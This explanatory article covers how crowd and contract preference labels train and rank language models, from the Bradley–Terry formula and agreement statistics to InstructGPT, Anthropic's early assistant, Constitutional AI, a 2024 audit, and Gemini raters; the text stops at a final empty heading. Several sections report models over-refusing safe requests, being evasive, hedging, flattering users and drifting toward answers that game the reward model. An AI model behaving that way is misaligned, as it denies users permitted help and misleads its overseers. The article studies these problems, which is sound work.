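# Preference data from crowd raters and contractors: what it tells an AI system about good judgement, and what it leaves out

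## How choices between two answers become a reward or a ranking

Preference data are records of what people thought of an AI system's outputs. In the most common form, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In another, the person scores a single answer. AI developers collect very large numbers of these records from paid workers, specialists and ordinary users. They use them to train language models (systems that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT) to give answers people are likely to prefer, and to rank finished models against one another.

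A rater is anyone whose judgement is recorded. Crowd raters are recruited in bulk, usually through an online platform. Contract raters work through a firm that sells such judgements, and expert raters have training in the relevant field, such as medicine. A preference label records one judgement, such as that one answer was better than another or that an answer deserved four out of five.

Developers turned to preference labels because much of what makes an answer good can't be written as a formula. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. No program can check that the way it can check a sum, but most people can pick a favourite, even if they couldn't have written either poem.

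### From the rater's screen to a reward

A user might ask a language model for a letter declining a wedding invitation, and the model produces two versions. A is short and warm, and B is long and correct. A contract rater who has the developer's written instructions reads both, thinks A is slightly better and clicks near the middle of a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and the eight-point scale that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used in early work, which had no tie option, so the rater had to favour one answer. Before training, Anthropic discarded how strongly the rater preferred an answer, as others have since, and kept only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

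That record enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, largely by having it imitate sample answers. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end. The reward model takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number that predicts how well raters would like the answer. Finally, the language model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

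No person needs to read the answers in that last step. The raters' choices affect them only through the reward model, which generalises from thousands of those choices to requests that no rater saw. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and a language model trained too hard against it drifts towards answers that score well for reasons no rater had in mind. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Some skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

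### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from clicks to numbers, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a score and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the gap d between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives the natural logarithm of the odds, d = ln(P / (1 − P)). *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) starts from this form. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. If they choose A 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one and the gap is about 2.20.

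Training a reward model means searching for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair the algorithm computes a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores give to the choice the rater actually made. At a gap of 1.10 the penalty is 0.29 for a label that favours A and 1.39 for a label that favours B. If three labels in four favour A, the average penalty is smallest at exactly that gap, and this is how a pile of either-or clicks turns into a graded number. (A real pair often has only one label, so the reward model has to work out the gap from choices between similar answers.)

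Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. The rater's label is also relative. Both letters may have been poor, and if both answers to a medical question were wrong, the "chosen" one was, as Lambert points out, only less wrong than the other.

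Evaluation applies the same formula to whole models instead of single answers. The simplest summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, but this depends on which models it is compared with. Suppose model M beats a weak model W 75% of the time and model N beats W 90% of the time. M then scores 1.10 above W and N scores 2.20 above W, so the formula predicts that N would beat M 75% of the time, even if raters never compared the two. A leaderboard is a list of such scores, often converted to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 1.10 becomes about 191 points.

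The accuracy of the prediction about M and N depends on whether a single scale lies behind the choices. Suppose raters prefer M to N for its brevity, N to W for its thoroughness and W to M for its tone, each time by 75% to 25%. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three models the same score and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair.

### What a single number leaves out

The first information lost is the rater's reason for choosing. The rater may have preferred the short letter for its warmth or its length, or because the long one misspelled the bride's name, but the label is the same in each case. Lambert lists what a single reward has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's own psychology and culture and the layout of the screen. A reward model fits whatever features best separate the chosen answers from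 the rejected ones. If warm letters also tend to be short, it may reward shortness.

The developer then discards strength of preference by reducing an eight-point scale to a binary record. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that one public dataset leaves out pairs that raters found indistinguishable, because the formula applied to binary choices doesn't allow for ties. It also found that reward models trained to predict numerical ratings performed much better than models trained on pairwise choices between the same answers. Earlier work with much larger models had found the two methods about equal, so the advantage of ratings may not hold at every model size.

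Training can take some account of how strongly raters preferred an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open collection of human preference labels. It describes conventional reward models trained with a version of the Bradley–Terry penalty that gives more weight to pairs where the rater had a strong preference. It also describes "generative" reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The critique gives the reward model's reasons, which may differ from the rater's.

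The identity of the people who disagreed disappears too. A 75% preference can mean that every rater wavers and picks A three times in four, or that three-quarters of raters always want A and the rest never do. The formula gives ln 3 either way. It also gives ln 3 if the three-quarters barely care and the remaining quarter find A offensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that reward learning of this kind can behave like a hidden social welfare function, that is, a rule for weighing different people's interests against each other which nobody openly chose. DPO, it adds, has the same problem. Training then widens the effect. An algorithm that simply maximised the reward would produce A every time, and the quarter who wanted B would never get it. (The penalty for drifting from the starting point softens this somewhat.)

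### How often raters agree

Because one score represents many people, it matters how much their judgements agree. Raw agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters made the same choice. It is harder to interpret than it looks, because two people choosing between two answers by coin toss will agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

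kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two options each get half the votes, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.13 / 0.50 = 0.26. Kappa can fall much further below the observed agreement when the votes are lopsided. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) ran two automatic filters for controversial questions on a set of 7,795. The filters agreed on 87% of the questions. But one flagged about 1% and the other about 13%, so they would have agreed on nearly 86% by chance, and kappa was 0.09.

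Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Kraus and Kroll needed it because they put 50 of the disputed questions to 80 people, each of whom saw only ten. The alpha was 0.21 for whether a question called for a subjective or value-based answer.

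For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. An ICC of 1 means that all the raters gave any one answer the same score. Of the several versions of the ICC, one measures the reliability of a single rater's scores and another measures the reliability of a whole panel's average. The panel's figure is higher whenever the raters agree at all, so an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

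Kappa and alpha are 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. If raters agree 40% of the time on an even two-way choice, kappa is −0.20. A negative ICC means that scores for the same answer were further apart than chance would predict. If one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, the ICC is −1. A slightly negative figure from a small sample may be an accident, but a clearly negative one suggests that the raters were applying opposite standards, in which case the average of their scores would represent neither rater's view.

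### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement says how raters relate to one another. Under strong assumptions it also gives an estimate of how often they are right. Suppose that each pair has one better answer, that every rater finds it with the same probability p, and that one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. Two raters agree if both are right, which happens with probability p × p. They also agree if both are wrong, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), because with only two options two wrong raters must have picked the same wrong one. So agreement a is

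a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 63% corresponds to raters who are right about 75% of the time, and agreement of 73%, which Shen and colleagues quote for general instruction-following tasks, corresponds to about 84%. By this estimate, raters are right more often than they agree, because two raters match only when both are right or both are wrong.

The equation has a second solution, however, because swapping p for 1 − p leaves a unchanged. Agreement of 63% is equally consistent with raters being right 75% of the time and 25% of the time. Other evidence is needed to establish that the raters are right more than half the time.

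### Reliability, validity and the majority vote

The ambiguity is an instance of an old distinction in measurement between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Kraus and Kroll describe a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coding was reliable, but few viewers would accept it as a description of violence.

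For preference labels the distinction decides whether collecting more of them helps. Random error consists of mistakes that differ from rater to rater, and these cancel as labels accumulate. Shared bias is a lean that most raters have in common, and it does not cancel. Take two pools of raters, each facing a pair of answers of which one really is better. In one pool every rater is right 63% of the time, independently of the others. (That is 63% accuracy, a different thing from the 63% agreement used earlier.) In the other pool, 70% of raters lean towards the worse answer, perhaps because it is longer and sounds more confident. Decide each case by majority vote:

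| | One rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 25 is right | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 63% | 69% | about 91% | 53% |
| Shared bias | 30% | 22% | about 2% | 58% |

The 69% is the chance that all three raters are right (0.63³ = 0.25) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.63² × 0.37 = 0.44). For the biased pool, the same calculation with 0.70 gives a 78% chance that a majority vote of three raters is wrong. With 25 raters, that chance rises to about 98%. The last column shows that raters in the biased pool agree with each other more often than raters in the noisy pool do, so a developer who chose between the pools based on agreement would choose the raters who are usually wrong.

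Reward models behave similarly because they also combine many labels. Shen and colleagues took four public preference datasets and randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a growing share of the pairs. They report that performance held up until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. But guessing gets half the pairs right, so a model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would be at 55%, close to chance. The models did become less confident, with their predicted preferences moving towards 50%.

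If raters favour answer A over answer B 75% of the time and 30% of their labels are flipped at random, A still wins 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.10 to 0.41 but keeps its sign. A bias that raters share can reverse the sign, and collecting more labels from the same pool then makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

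### Disagreement as error and disagreement as information

All of this arithmetic assumes that one answer really is better. Some disagreement among raters may not come from mistakes, and there are two established ways to interpret it.

One view treats disagreement between raters as error and assumes that each item has a correct label, which careful work can recover. People lose concentration, instructions are unclear, and even counting tasks produce conflicting counts. On this view, keeping every label means keeping accidental clicks too, so the data should be cleaned. This can be done by taking the majority's choice, having the raters talk until they agree, bringing in another rater to break the tie, or dropping the items on which agreement is poor.

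Disagreement between raters can be read as information that people want different things, in which case the spread of answers is itself the result. Kraus and Kroll give the example of someone who writes of the misery in some men's eyes and adds "Bless them!" When the question is whether this is religious speech, they expect raters' answers to vary with where the raters live and what they believe. A majority vote on such a question mostly reflects which kind of person was more common in the sample. On this reading, a developer should keep the whole distribution of labels, recruit raters who resemble the eventual users, and compare the spread of a model's judgments with the spread among people.

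For Kraus and Kroll, whether a deviation counts as an error depends on the task. Their scale runs from counting the words in a document, where a deviation is wrong, to identifying sexist or political language, where people have to draw on their own experience. Preference labels are hard to place on that scale because one pair of answers can differ in both a date and tone. Agreement figures don't help, because an alpha of 0.21 can result from careless raters, sincere disagreement, or many raters having no opinion and picking something anyway (survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes). The Bradley–Terry formula fits a 75–25 split equally well in each case. But a developer who trains on the resulting score treats the minority as mistaken, whether or not the developer believes they were.

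### Where human labels still count in 2026

Developers now supplement human labels with two cheaper signals. For mathematics and programming, they can reward a model when its answer matches the known solution or its code passes the tests. For many other tasks, another language model can compare the answers. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per request, and the cost of a capable model's judgement at less than a cent. Developers also have models mark answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria with points attached, so that they can automate marking for tasks with no single checkable solution.

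According to Lambert, AI has replaced people more in some parts of training and evaluation than in others. Model-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones in the first training step, which teaches a model to follow requests. The evidence on preference labels conflicts. Academic studies find that AI-generated labels do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Models do much of the scoring in evaluations, but people still have to create the test questions and determine the correct answers. Direct human comparison has also become a business. Arena, which runs the best-known public leaderboard based on such comparisons, reached annualised revenue of about 100 million dollars in 2026, according to Lambert, within some eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

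A model used in place of a human rater has usually been trained with RLHF itself, so training a new model on its choices can pass on the preferences of earlier raters, including any biases they shared. Developers have not made public how much of the latest models' preference training comes from people and how much from other models.

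## The contractors behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant

In early 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic described in detail the people whose choices had shaped their first general-purpose assistants. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contract raters, whom it had tested and given detailed instructions. Anthropic trained its assistant on the choices of crowd raters, whom it mostly let decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In both cases people clearly preferred the resulting model to the one it started from, but the model also picked up habits that the company had not wanted.

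### The summarisation work that came first

OpenAI supervised its raters closely because an earlier project had gone badly. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelance workers picked the best of several model outputs. They made the same choice as a researcher 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Chance agreement is lower with several options than with two, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones below. The workers liked summaries that copied from the post, and the model learned to copy. The workers thought its summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

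Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised the raters much more closely. They gave contractors detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, commented regularly on their work and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. On a subset of the comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Training with these labels also improved the summaries. Raters preferred the output of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to summaries written by people 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

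Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a good summary here meant one they would judge good themselves, and that they hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons. High agreement between contractors and researchers therefore shows that the contractors had learned to judge as the researchers did, but not that Reddit's readers would choose the same summaries. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

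### How OpenAI picked its raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. OpenAI recruited contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a firm that sells labelled data. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers measured how well both sets of judgements matched their own. Candidates also replied to some delicate requests, and the researchers marked the replies out of seven. The last question asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for offensive language. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a team that could cover many groups.

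The cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a score of six out of seven for the written replies, though the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice by judgement. A test like this removes careless candidates, but it also removes careful ones who rank answers by a different standard, because their agreement with the researchers is just as low.

Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, and don't claim it reflects human values in general.

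### What OpenAI asked of them

A contractor saw a request, usually one a customer had typed into OpenAI's test site, and had to work out what the customer wanted without knowing how they would use the answer. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. For those tests, it also told them to look for answers that were clear, didn't ramble, and corrected any false assumption in the request. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

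The contractor scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, and then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 preference labels and nine give 36. Those 36 labels all come from a single reading, so if the contractor misunderstands one good answer and puts it last, all eight of its pairs may be wrong. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, fitting its training data too closely to predict new choices well. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one request together. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

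### What the labels bought

Raters preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters over GPT-3, OpenAI's existing language model, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. Some of the gain came from sample answers written by the contractors, which OpenAI used for training before it used any rankings. Raters preferred models trained on those answers over GPT-3, and they preferred models also trained with RLHF over both.

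GPT-3 was easy to beat because it had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions. For example, when asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, whereas InstructGPT began the story. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). It did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two public tests of social bias.

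OpenAI also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the contractors whose labels trained it. It hired a second group from the same suppliers, without screening them, and used none of their labels in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Its members also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the screened contractors.

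For a second check, the researchers divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by new ones. The small drop suggests the reward models didn't depend on a few individuals. But all five groups had passed the screening, so the experiment can't show how well the reward models would predict the choices of people OpenAI had turned away.

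### Anthropic's lighter instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) left far more to the raters. The researchers recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. They decided which workers to keep mainly by how well and how variedly they wrote to the model, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not select for agreement, and they hoped that the variety of a lightly checked crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

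Each rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies at every turn. In one task, the rater asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The other task was red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The rater tried to provoke something harmful, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply, which then counted as the worse one in training. Anthropic left out comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference.

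Anthropic told the raters that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have found by clicking them.

The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 pairs and found average agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. They suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set.

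Raters might have agreed even less if they'd had to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd raters agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% of the time on which was safer, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. If one answer is more useful and the other is safer, an overall preference also depends on how much each rater cares about safety.

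### Why the accuracy estimates are unsafe

By the formula in the previous section, OpenAI's raters would be right about 84% of the time and Anthropic's about 75%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the formula's assumptions don't fit these projects.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that 45% of pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and the other 55% are so close that raters effectively toss a coin. Two raters will agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the close ones, or 72.5% of the total. Each rater will also be right 72.5% of the time, well short of 84%. If 26% of pairs are obvious and 74% are coin tosses, agreement and accuracy are both 63%.

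It also assumes that both people are equally accurate, but Anthropic's figure is for agreement between crowd raters and researchers. If raters are right with probability p and researchers with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the agreement rate alone can't determine both p and q. Agreement of 63% could also mean that researchers are right 90% of the time and raters 66%, or that researchers are always right and raters are right 63% of the time.

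The mistakes weren't independent either. OpenAI's contractors followed the same instructions, asked the same researchers their questions and had passed a test of agreement with those researchers, all of which makes shared mistakes more likely. A request for a story about a frog may also have no single best answer.

The summarisation project offers only a partial test of how much disagreement was random, because its results fit random error and differences in taste equally well. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone were independently right 83% of the time, agreement would rise from 72% to about 78%, close to what they found. The arithmetic would be the same if 83% of people, researchers included, sincerely preferred one summary in each pair and 17% preferred the other.

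### Why noisy labels still produced useful models

Most of what the early models had to learn, such as answering a question instead of adding more questions, was obvious to almost any rater. A reward model can learn this even from unreliable labels, since random errors largely cancel. Bai and colleagues have some direct evidence of this. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd raters did, even though it had learned from those raters' choices.

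On a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model picked the intended answer 86% of the time. People averaged 75% on the same set, according to another research team. In the three cases where the reward model was confidently wrong, it scored a thorough-sounding but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. One of those answers gave the wrong number of electors in American presidential elections. One would expect such errors when raters rarely checked facts, but the researchers suggest they arose because people had written the misleading answers, while the reward model had trained only on answers written by models.

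Raters' choices became harder to predict as the assistant improved, because the remaining differences between answers were less obvious and harder to judge. Anthropic's reward model correctly predicted 74% of raters' choices between answers from the earliest model. Its accuracy fell to 70% when an earlier reward model had already picked out the better answers, and to 67% for answers from models trained with RLHF.

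### Habits that came with the labels

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when it should have answered. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and contractors may have rewarded hedging even when the answer was clear.

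Anthropic's early assistants were evasive. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on a harmful request, and that a model could learn to say it just by recognising such requests. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explained what was wrong with the request and perhaps tried to talk the person out of it. But raters kept choosing the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse, and after the first turn the data contained no sophisticated replies for the model to learn from.

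The two tasks also pulled in opposite directions. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, which means that it systematically preferred the wrong answers. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of ordinary requests for help during RLHF. (Researchers later found that the same data also favoured sycophancy, a habit that the section on GPT-4o takes up.)

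*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) attributes the evasiveness to crowd raters who rewarded it. This is a little unfair to the raters, because they were judging only harmlessness and an evasive answer is harmless. The paper itself says that the instructions probably produced much of the data favouring evasion, and that asking for the more harmful reply may have contributed.

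For its new tests, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if the two were equally harmless. The earlier assistant's lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful became much smaller. Anthropic had also switched to workers from another supplier, Surge AI, so the instruction may not explain the whole change, but the researchers believe it was the main reason. If so, one sentence in the instructions largely determined how much safer one model looked than the other.

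### Written principles in place of labels for harm

Anthropic then trained a new assistant without any human labels for harm. The researchers wrote 16 principles, one of which was to prefer the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A helpful model answered provocative requests, then criticised its answers using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote them. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers and had it produce pairs of new answers. Another language model chose the better answer in each pair, again using a randomly chosen principle.

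This produced 182,831 AI-generated labels for harmlessness, which Anthropic combined with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. In the basic version, Anthropic kept the probability the model gave each answer instead of recording only a winner, and got much better results. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Training on these taught the assistant to give more extreme answers, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%, which improved its behaviour.

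Bai and colleagues report that the new assistant was almost never evasive and that crowd raters judged it more harmless than assistants trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because raters now had instructions to mark down evasive answers and the older assistants had been trained on labels that rewarded them. Too much training could make the new assistant add stock reassurance to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

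Editing a principle is much easier than collecting tens of thousands of new labels, and anyone can read 16 principles and object to them. But a few researchers chose the principles, in what they described as an ad hoc way. Decisions about harm now depended on those researchers and on what the judging model had learned from its training text, rather than on the raters.

### The 2024 audit of the helpful-and-harmless data

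Anthropic published its human labels, and other developers have used them to train more than 200 models, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024). Chehbouni and colleagues examined about 4,200 answers that counted as the more harmless of a pair, a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% responded as one would hope, by refusing on safety grounds or explaining what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and counted as the better answer only because the alternative was worse.

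The raters hadn't necessarily made any mistakes. If a model offers one toxic reply and one meaningless reply, the meaningless one is less harmful. But a model trained on such labels may learn to fail. (The auditors judged each answer only once and did the judging themselves, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models on the data. The models refused 44% to 63% of unsafe requests, compared with at most about 1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. But they also refused 16% to 34% of safe requests. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's answers, up from 0.1%. Some of these answers only said that the model hadn't understood. The test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so such answers account for part of the increase in refusals.

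Refusals also varied with the group a request mentioned. One model refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming conversations, while "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpful ones. When the auditors removed all conversations whose prompts contained such identity terms, refusals of safe requests fell in two of the three models and barely changed in the third. Raters could cause this pattern without disliking any of these groups, just by mentioning them when trying to provoke the model.

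A second examination of the data, *SEAL* (2024), found only modest differences between preferred and rejected answers. It classed 78% of preferred answers and 70% of rejected ones as helpful, and 94% and 90% as harmless. These figures cover both tasks, and red teaming supplied only about a quarter of the data. Even so, the first audit's results imply that about 12% of all preferred answers were harmful, twice the share in *SEAL*, so the two must have used different standards for harm. Refusals made up 4.8% of both preferred and rejected answers. Raters could still have been rewarding evasiveness if they tended to prefer refusals in red teaming and reject them when people wanted help.

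Outsiders could check all this because Anthropic had released the data. The leading laboratories now have a commercial reason to keep theirs private. The 2022 agreement rates are a poor guide to those of the raters the leading developers hired in 2025 and 2026. The 2022 raters compared answers from much weaker models, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that the choice gets harder as the answers improve.

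## Paid raters short of time and unable to check the answer

Most people could see that InstructGPT had started the story about the frog and that GPT-3 hadn't. A wrong drug dose in a page of fluent medical advice is much harder to spot. To catch it, a rater has to know the subject or have time to look it up, and several contract raters who judged Google's chatbot Gemini say they had neither the knowledge nor the time.

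The raters worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, or for staffing firms that supplied it with workers. Workers told the Guardian for a September 2025 report that GlobalLogic began with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and built the team up to almost 2,000. Casilli (2025) reposted the report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for super raters. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that the two groups did the same kind of work, but super raters usually had a master's degree or doctorate.

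### Minutes per task

One rater told the Guardian that she had 30 minutes per task when she started and 15 after about six months. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Another rater said the usual task was to choose between two responses and mark whether each was true and cited accurate sources. Reading two 500-word responses at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes about four minutes, which leaves about 11 of the 15 minutes to check every claim in both.

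Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer, had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, also a writer, was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity. Supervisors soon asked why she had spent an hour on one task, and two months later one told her to "just get the numbers done".

Some earlier accounts describe a much faster pace. In The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, published in 2024, a GlobalLogic worker describes close to a thousand tasks a day, in testimony that seven colleagues also signed. An anthropologist says she and her team of four got through 12,000 queries in four days. If four people each worked eight hours a day, they spent less than 40 seconds on each query. That must have been different work from checking 500-word responses, but the newspaper doesn't say what each query required.

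### The rule against skipping

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic raters were instructed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". One contractor had thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to "someone better". New guidelines barred raters from skipping requests that needed specialist knowledge. They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, they could then skip only when much of the information was missing or when the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

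A super rater later told the Guardian that he got several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he knew nothing about either. Jackson-Artis, whose job included entering information as well as rating it, had to add details on chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

A Google spokesperson replied that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood, such as formatting. This is reasonable if Google keeps ratings of formatting separate from ratings of the whole answer. But a rater who can't follow the astrophysics may prefer a tidy wrong answer to a correct one that is badly laid out. If Google records only that preference, it will count the same as a physicist's in a reward model or quality score. The rater's note would show the difference, but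 Google hasn't said what it does with the notes.

### Changing guidelines and negotiated agreement

Raters also had to apply rules that changed. In April 2025 GlobalLogic circulated new guidelines, which the Guardian has seen. Under them, a model could essentially repeat hate speech, sexually explicit material or lies that the user had supplied without committing a safety violation, so long as it didn't generate them itself. Sawyer said responses that had been unacceptable a year earlier were now "perfectly permissible". Google said its hate speech policies hadn't changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its rules for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm.

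Such a change matters for anyone who pools old and new labels. If raters marked a type of answer as a violation in 2024 and as acceptable in 2025, the combined data look as if the raters disagreed. A reward model trained on them would learn a weak preference that no rater ever held.

When two raters gave different ratings, GlobalLogic had them meet to resolve the difference. One worker said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their answers. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the Guardian that discussion can improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. Discussion also makes agreement figures much less informative. Two raters who agree after judging separately provide two pieces of evidence, but if one persuaded or wore down the other, a record of perfect agreement may contain only one.

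OpenAI had answered its contractors' questions in a shared chat room. At GlobalLogic, according to Fraizer, managers did not let content moderators ask one another too many questions, yet expected 97% accuracy. In the summarisation project described earlier, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Moderation may have clearer rules than summarising, but where careful raters can disagree, a rater can reach 97% only by learning to predict the checker's answer.

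### Google's account of the ratings

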